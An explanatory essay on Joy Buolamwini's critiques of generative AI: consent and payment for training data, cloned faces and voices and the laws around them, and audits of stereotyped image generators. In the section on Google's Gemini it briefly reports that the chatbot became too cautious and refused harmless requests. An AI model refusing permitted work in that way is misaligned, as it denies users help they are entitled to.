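Someone who agrees that developers should ask permission might still doubt that they can. Sag argues that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does at ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters, but not for billions. In his view, the widely reported deals cover a tiny fraction of the data needed to train a leading model. A developer can license Reddit posts because one company controls access to them, but it can't track down everyone who ever posted a recipe online.

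The Justice Department also says that if training required licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could pay for them. Small developers would drop out, leaving an oligopoly, and the fees would work mainly as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies".

Mantegna has a further objection, which should especially worry Buolamwini because she began by criticising unrepresentative datasets and a strict consent rule could produce more of them. If the best data costs money, developers have a reason to use cheaper, worse data, and their models may become more biased. Someone building a medical chatbot might skip the licensed journals and train on old, out-of-copyright textbooks, including whatever those books assumed about women or Black patients.

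Buolamwini's remedies are only a partial solution. "Know your data" checks do not make it cheaper to obtain billions of permissions. Her call for a "start-over" implies that she would accept a large cost, and perhaps less capable models, to get them. This position is coherent, but it does not solve the problem of bias.

Others have given more practical answers. The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, told Judge Stein that licences for AI training are workable, in a brief that the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh joined. Pasquale and Sun point to robots.txt, a small file in which a website can tell automated programs to stay away. Many AI developers ignored it. This considerably weakens the argument that seeking consent is impractical, because reading a posted refusal takes almost no effort. The difficulty of finding a billion owners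 who have stated no preference doesn't justify ignoring the owners who have refused.

The worry about oligopoly depends on how developers would pay. A flat fee for every work would hurt small firms most, but a charge that rises with revenue or applies only to companies above a certain size would not.

### Who would get the money

Mantegna agrees with much of Buolamwini's diagnosis. She writes that AI companies have taken creative workers' output unethically and now threaten their livelihoods. But she thinks copyright is the wrong remedy.

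Her main reason is that copyright protects owners, who are often not the people who made the work. A record label or a games studio may own everything its artists produce. She borrows Rebecca Giblin and Cory Doctorow's comparison from *Chokepoint Capitalism*, that giving creators more copyright is like giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will also take. Consent can fail in the same way. If every studio adds a clause permitting AI training, an illustrator who needs the job will sign it.

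Copyright is also expensive to enforce. Mantegna cites estimates that a federal copyright case costs $278,000 on average from the pre-trial stage through appeal, and that a full-time author earned $17,500 from writing in 2015. At those rates, one case would take almost 16 years of an average author's writing income, and the author might then have to sue another developer. Class actions spread the cost but give their members little say in strategy. Copyright also does not protect style, so an artist who won on every point of law could still face many imitations.

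Mantegna also asks why copyright should reward only some of the people whose labour goes into a model. She argues that workers who label toxic material are as necessary as novelists, yet copyright gives them nothing. Buolamwini has also objected to these workers' low pay, so the two share a concern for how they are treated.

Buolamwini can reply that she asked for creative rights, which need not mean more copyright. The four Cs describe what a company owes to the person who made the work, and she also wants new legislation. This largely answers the objection, but most of the broader rights she and Mantegna would prefer still have to be passed into law. Copyright already exists, and it is why Anthropic had to pay $1.5 billion. Until the broader rights become law, copyright remains an author's main leverage.

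### Levies and licences

Pasquale and Sun propose legislation with two parts. Creators who object could require an AI provider to remove their works from its databases, once they had documented an infringement. For everyone else, a central authority would collect a levy from AI providers and distribute it to the owners of works used without a licence. The rules could apply to the largest providers first, which would partly answer the Justice Department's point about small firms.

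They argue that the companies would benefit too, because models depend on human work. If cheap imitations drive writers and artists out of business, future models will have less to learn from.

The levy would compensate creators without billions of negotiations. The opt-out would give them some control, but neither part deals with credit. The plan is weakest on consent, because a provider could use a work until its owner discovered and documented the infringement, which is hard when companies keep their training data secret. An opt-out also would not change models already trained.

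Dividing the levy would also be difficult. If it raised $1 billion and the authority split the money equally among the LAION collection's 5.85 billion images, each would earn 17 cents. Paying more for works that influence the output more would be fairer, but Mantegna considers it nearly impossible to trace one work's influence through a model at that scale. The money would go to copyright owners, so her lunch-money objection also applies. Pasquale and Sun acknowledge that many creators have sold their rights, but reply that the price a publisher will pay for a copyright depends partly on what it can earn from it later. That is plausible for a novelist with a good agent, but less so for an illustrator on a standard contract.

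Private licences pay more but reach fewer people. In 2025 Amazon agreed to license the New York Times's journalism for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, paid to the newspaper rather than directly to its reporters. A HarperCollins offer in late 2024 was closer to Buolamwini's formula. The publisher invited some non-fiction authors to let an AI company train on selected books for three years, at a reported $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. Authors could refuse, and the permission expired, so the offer included consent, compensation and some control. But it reached only authors whose books a large publisher thought worth offering.

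There is little evidence on whether creators would accept such terms. Kyi and colleagues held 20 interviews to compare what creative workers want with how companies and governments now handle AI training. They describe the role of consent, credit and compensation as nuanced, which is a reason not to treat the three as a single demand that all creators share. So few interviews can show what kinds of views people hold, but not how many would sell or at what price.

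### Where the sides part

The deepest disagreement is over whether lawful use can still be wrong. Mantegna and Buolamwini both separate legality from ethics, so a ruling by Judge Stein for or against OpenAI would not settle whether Buolamwini is right about consent. But the defenders of fair use also have a moral argument. Nobody thinks an art student needs permission to study a living painter's pictures, learn the style and compete for the same commissions, so they ask why a company should need it to do the same with software. The best answer is scale, because one student can take only a few commissions, whereas a generator can serve every customer at once. That is a good reason to think the company owes the painter something, but a weaker reason to think the painter should be able to forbid the learning.

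Opt-in and opt-out differ mainly in how they treat people who never reply. Suppose 20 of 100 illustrators would agree to let developers train on their work, 20 would object and 60 never see the request. A developer could use the work of 20 illustrators under opt-in and 80 under opt-out. European law lets owners opt out of commercial text and data mining, and the EU's AI Act is meant to hold companies that sell models in Europe to its copyright rules wherever they trained them. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts this with the American government's position. Buolamwini asks for more than either, because she wants consent "from the beginning".

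A levy would pay creators without giving them a right to refuse. The law already allows this in some cases. In the United States, anyone may record a cover of a released song by paying a set rate, even if the songwriter objects. Songwriters accept the rule partly because a cover can bring listeners back to the original, which an AI-generated imitation seldom does. A levy may be the best creators can get for models that already exist, since it is too late to refuse. But developers can still ask before training new models, and a levy alone would give nothing of value to an artist who doesn't want to take part.

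## Cloned faces and voices, and stereotyped images

Generative AI can also harm people who never published a drawing or a song. Buolamwini objects that generators let strangers copy a person's face or voice, and that their pictures show stereotypes more extreme than real-world inequalities.

### From misidentification to cloning

Face recognition can fail by mistaking one person for another, as happened to Robert Williams in Detroit, whereas a deepfake causes harm by reproducing the right person's likeness. Buolamwini drew this contrast in a March 2024 talk, covered in SXSW's *A Keynote Conversation with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2024). She said that anyone with a photo on social media was probably in the database of Clearview AI, a company that had scraped over 30 billion photos. Besides the risk of a false match, generative AI had added a new one, because "your own face, your own likeness" could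 now appear in a deepfake. In her interview with Syed, she called such copies "biometric clones".

Buolamwini told SuperDataScience about a case from the introduction to her book. A woman answers the phone and hears what sounds like her daughter sobbing that "bad men" have her. Another voice then demands money, but the daughter is safe on the trip her mother thought she was on. Buolamwini added that cloned voices could also defeat the voice checks that protect some people's finances.

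A voice-cloning program is usually trained on many speakers to learn how voices differ. It can then estimate what is distinctive about one person's voice from a recording and read any text aloud in that voice. Buolamwini and her host had both put hours of suitable recordings online, and his podcast was on episode 727.

She said "Celebrity won't save you" about her other example, Tom Hanks. In 2023 an advertisement used an AI-generated version of the actor to promote what she described to WHYY as "a product he had never even heard of".

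These anecdotes show that cloning can hurt people, but not how often it does. The cases also need different remedies. Extortion is already a crime, and a new right over her daughter's voice would not have helped the mother find an anonymous caller. A lawsuit might solve Hanks's problem if he could identify the advertiser. A right over one's likeness is most useful against businesses that victims can locate, such as advertisers, social media platforms and companies that sell cloning tools.

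### Biometric rights and the gap in copyright

On the same programme, Buolamwini challenged President Biden to make the United States lead on "biometric rights", which she said concerned "our essence, our actual likeness". She told Syed that these rights should protect faces and voices from "algorithms of exploitation", and she urged travellers to show they value such rights by refusing face scans at airports. The term therefore covers collecting a person's bodily data as well as copying it.

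Copyright doesn't cover most of this. It protects original works that someone has created and recorded in some form, such as a photograph or a song. Nobody is the author of Hanks's face, and his voice is distinct from any recording of it. The photographer usually owns the copyright in a portrait of Hanks, and the studio usually owns the copyright in a film. Either could license its work to an AI company, and copyright law would give Hanks no say.

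Many US states partly fill this gap with a "right of publicity", which lets people stop others from exploiting their identity commercially. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Ford's advertising agency had permission to use a song, but the singer Bette Midler had turned down the job, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court accepted that nobody can copyright a voice, but held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful in California. The right varies from state to state and is more useful to celebrities than to people like the mother in Buolamwini's example.

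### Scarlett Johansson and the limits of the right

In May 2024, some users thought Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI replied that the voice belonged to "a different professional actress using her own natural speaking voice", as Grantham-Philips (2024) reported in *OpenAI says chatbot voice is 'not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson'*. OpenAI declined to name her, citing privacy, but paused the voice. Johansson said that Sam Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the system, and that she had refused. Altman had posted the single word "her" on the day OpenAI unveiled its new model, GPT-4o.

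If OpenAI's account is right, the unnamed actress agreed to the recording, and she has as good a claim to her voice as Johansson has to hers. A right to forbid every similar voice would let famous people put less famous ones out of work. But a right that covered only exact copies would be easy to evade, because a company could hire an impressionist. A reasonable right would depend more on what the company did than on how alike the voices sound.

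| What a company does | Should Johansson be able to stop it? |
|---|---|
| Clones her voice from her films without permission | Yes |
| Hires an actress and tells her to imitate Johansson | Yes, at least for a commercial product |
| Hires an actress whose natural voice is similar | No |
| Hires that actress, then hints in its advertising that the voice is Johansson's | She should be able to stop the advertising, but not the other woman's work |

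OpenAI described hiring the voice actress in the ordinary way. Altman's request to Johansson and his later post give reason to suspect that the resemblance was welcome, but they do not establish that anyone asked the voice actress to imitate Johansson. The post came eight months after ChatGPT's voices came out in September 2023. OpenAI's instructions to the voice actress would be much better evidence.

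### The Take It Down Act and the NO FAKES bill

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar's office describes as a joint effort with the Republican Ted Cruz, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. It also requires online platforms to remove such images and any copies within 48 hours of a request. The act covers deepfakes, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice reprinted in Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026).

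The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC invites people to report platforms that miss the deadline. But the act covers only intimate images, so it would not have helped Hanks or the mother who got the false kidnapping call.

The NO FAKES bill is closer to what Buolamwini asked for. It would create a federal right over a person's voice and visual likeness, according to S&P Global. People could sue anyone who distributed an unauthorised AI replica of them, and any platform that hosted one knowing it was unauthorised. The bill exempts some replicas on free-speech grounds. It would override future state laws on digital replicas but not existing ones, so states might be unable to add stronger protection later.

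The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). A single senator can do this when a sponsor tries to pass a bill without a recorded vote. The bill was still not law in early December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

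Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, includes the bill in its *Harms Resources*, along with the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims of explicit deepfakes sue the people who made them.

Civil-liberties groups object that such laws would suppress legitimate speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that NO FAKES would add "another layer of internet censorship" without addressing the real privacy harms. If a satirist posts a fake speech by a senator, and the senator's office correctly complains that he did not consent, the platform has to decide whether an exemption applies. It loses almost nothing by deleting the video but risks a lawsuit by keeping it. The exemptions might protect the satirist in court, but few such disputes would get that far.

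The objection is strongest for political deepfakes, because a deceptive video of a candidate and a satirical one may use the same technique, and a platform has to tell them apart quickly. These deepfakes also worry Buolamwini. The Stanford Daily reported that at her event with Altman she spoke of synthetic media in elections and of misinformation about the conflict in Gaza. The objection is much weaker for Hanks's case, because a false endorsement in an advertisement has little value as speech. A law limited to advertisements, fraud and intimate images would cover her main examples with less risk to satire.

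A law with a narrow aim can still be badly written. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which edits pictures to make people look nude, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to overturn the ban. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt thinks these apps deserve public contempt, but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects it to fail under the First Amendment.

### What Stable Diffusion drew

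Buolamwini's evidence on stereotyped pictures comes mainly from a 2023 Bloomberg test, which the reporters Dina Bass and Leonardo Nicoletti explained in Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023). They gave the image generator Stable Diffusion generic prompts for seven well-paid and seven badly paid jobs. *Stable Biases*, a summary of the test, reports 300 pictures for each job, or 4,200. Further prompts for criminal stereotypes, such as "inmate" and "drug dealer", brought the total to more than 5,000.

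The well-paid workers in the pictures were mostly lighter-skinned men. Women and people with darker skin appeared more often in low-paid jobs, and the pictures of criminals mostly showed darker-skinned men. Only about 3% of the 300 judges pictured were women, compared with 34% of judges in the United States.

Bass pointed out that the comparison is imperfect, because Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from all over the world. But a shortfall of 31 percentage points is too large to dismiss for that reason alone. She also worried that skewed pictures would fill the web and later generators would be trained on them, making the skew worse.

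Buolamwini told SuperDataScience that the systems Bloomberg tested took society's biases and "made them worse", "because you're doing it probabilistically". Some people defend generators by saying that the pictures only reflect a biased society. Buolamwini said on WHYY that she had once thought of AI as a mirror but now saw "a kaleidoscope of distortion".

A program that works with probabilities exaggerates an imbalance only if something also pushes it towards the typical case. If it drew women in 34% of its pictures of judges, it would match the US judiciary. But if it always drew the more likely gender, a profession that was two-thirds male would appear entirely male. Image generators commonly have a setting that makes them follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety, which may have a similar, milder effect.

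### Amplified compared with what?

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the bias in its training data. They could do this because the data, the LAION collection of captioned pictures, was public. They generated 500 pictures for every combination of 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A portrait photo of" followed by the occupation. A program then labelled the people in both the training and the generated pictures as male or female.

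For each occupation, let *G* be the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. Their measure of amplification is

*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

*A* is how much further the generated pictures are from an even split than the training pictures are. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers, which is 25 percentage points from an even split, and in 10% of the generated ones, which is 40 points from it, so *A* = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which seems to confirm Buolamwini's claim.

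But caption writers, unlike researchers writing prompts, tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions specified it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. A prompt with only the word "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions that usually go with pictures of men. Seshadri and colleagues then looked only at engineer captions that did not mention gender. Women appeared in 10% of those pictures, the same share as in the generated ones, so there was no longer any amplification for engineers.

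They repeated the comparison with training captions that were progressively more like the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts.

| What they compared | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
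| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the generator's amplification, because a caption that says "female mechanic" already specifies the gender. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05. Some amplification also remained in the stricter comparisons. With the "portrait photo" prompt, it was still 8.72 points when the captions met both conditions.

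Buolamwini's claim that the pictures exaggerate real inequalities still holds, at least for the Stable Diffusion of 2023. She was comparing the pictures with society, which Seshadri and colleagues say is a different question from theirs. A child who asks for a picture of an engineer will see a woman one time in ten, whatever the cause. Her explanation is less well supported. Much of the apparent exaggeration came from which pictures people put online and how they captioned them, and this fits her older idea of power shadows better than it fits a fault in the probabilistic method.

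If captions are a large part of the problem, developers could rewrite them to resemble what users type, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. Testing with a single wording can also mislead. In their tests, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, but "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

### Google's failed correction

A developer can also try to correct the pictures without fixing the data. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023) warned that technical fixes were insufficient and that OpenAI's DALL-E showed substantial biases despite the company's guardrails. In February 2024, Google's attempt at such a correction went badly wrong.

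Google had tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a wide range of people. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that it produced a racially diverse group when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and that it added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating people about three weeks after launching the feature. Writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) admitted that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". He wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" (quoted in Engadget, *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*). Gemini had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

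Varying race and gender is a reasonable response to a request for "a judge", which leaves both open. Google applied the same correction to a request for German soldiers in 1943, which leaves much less open. The episode is good evidence against blanket corrections, but it does not show that the original skew was harmless or that developers should leave it alone. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a related weakness of such methods, which can shift the visible proportions without examining the model's underlying picture of a generic human.

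### Audits of later generators

Bloomberg's figures describe a system from 2023, and results since then vary by developer. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that two versions of Stable Diffusion still favoured men, while Meta's Emu was more balanced and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 favoured women. The researchers noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts before passing them to the generator, which may explain the reversal.

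For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. On average, women's share of the pictures was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of those jobs in US labour statistics. Women are 48% of American scientists, but between 82% and 99% of the generated scientists were men. The bias worsened from version 1.5 to the later SDXL, then partly receded in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

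They labelled the pictures with DeepFace, a gender classifier like those in Gender Shades. If DeepFace mistook some women for men, the gap would look too large. But even for the model that drew the most female scientists, a fair set of 100 pictures would have produced the same result only if DeepFace had mislabelled 30 of the 48 women in it. That error rate, over 60%, is far above the 34.7% of the worst classifier in Gender Shades.

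Other generators have the same problem as Stable Diffusion. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, tested five generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3, for gender and ethnicity bias in pictures of occupations, and found systematic biases. They also asked people to judge bias in the pictures, and these judgements agreed only partly with the established measures. So a generator that scores well on those measures may still look biased to the people who use it.

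Stereotypes also appear when the prompt mentions no job. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared neutral faces from eight Western and Chinese models with the world's population. All eight produced too many young adults, and only two, Kolors and Wan2.1, came close to an equal split of men and women. In all but the most skewed model, 23% to 74% of the faces would have to belong to a different racial group to match the world's population.

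There is less evidence on newer commercial systems. Gupta and Brown tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations and found somewhat less bias than in the Stable Diffusion models. The difference was small, at 0.08 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and they call the comparison exploratory.
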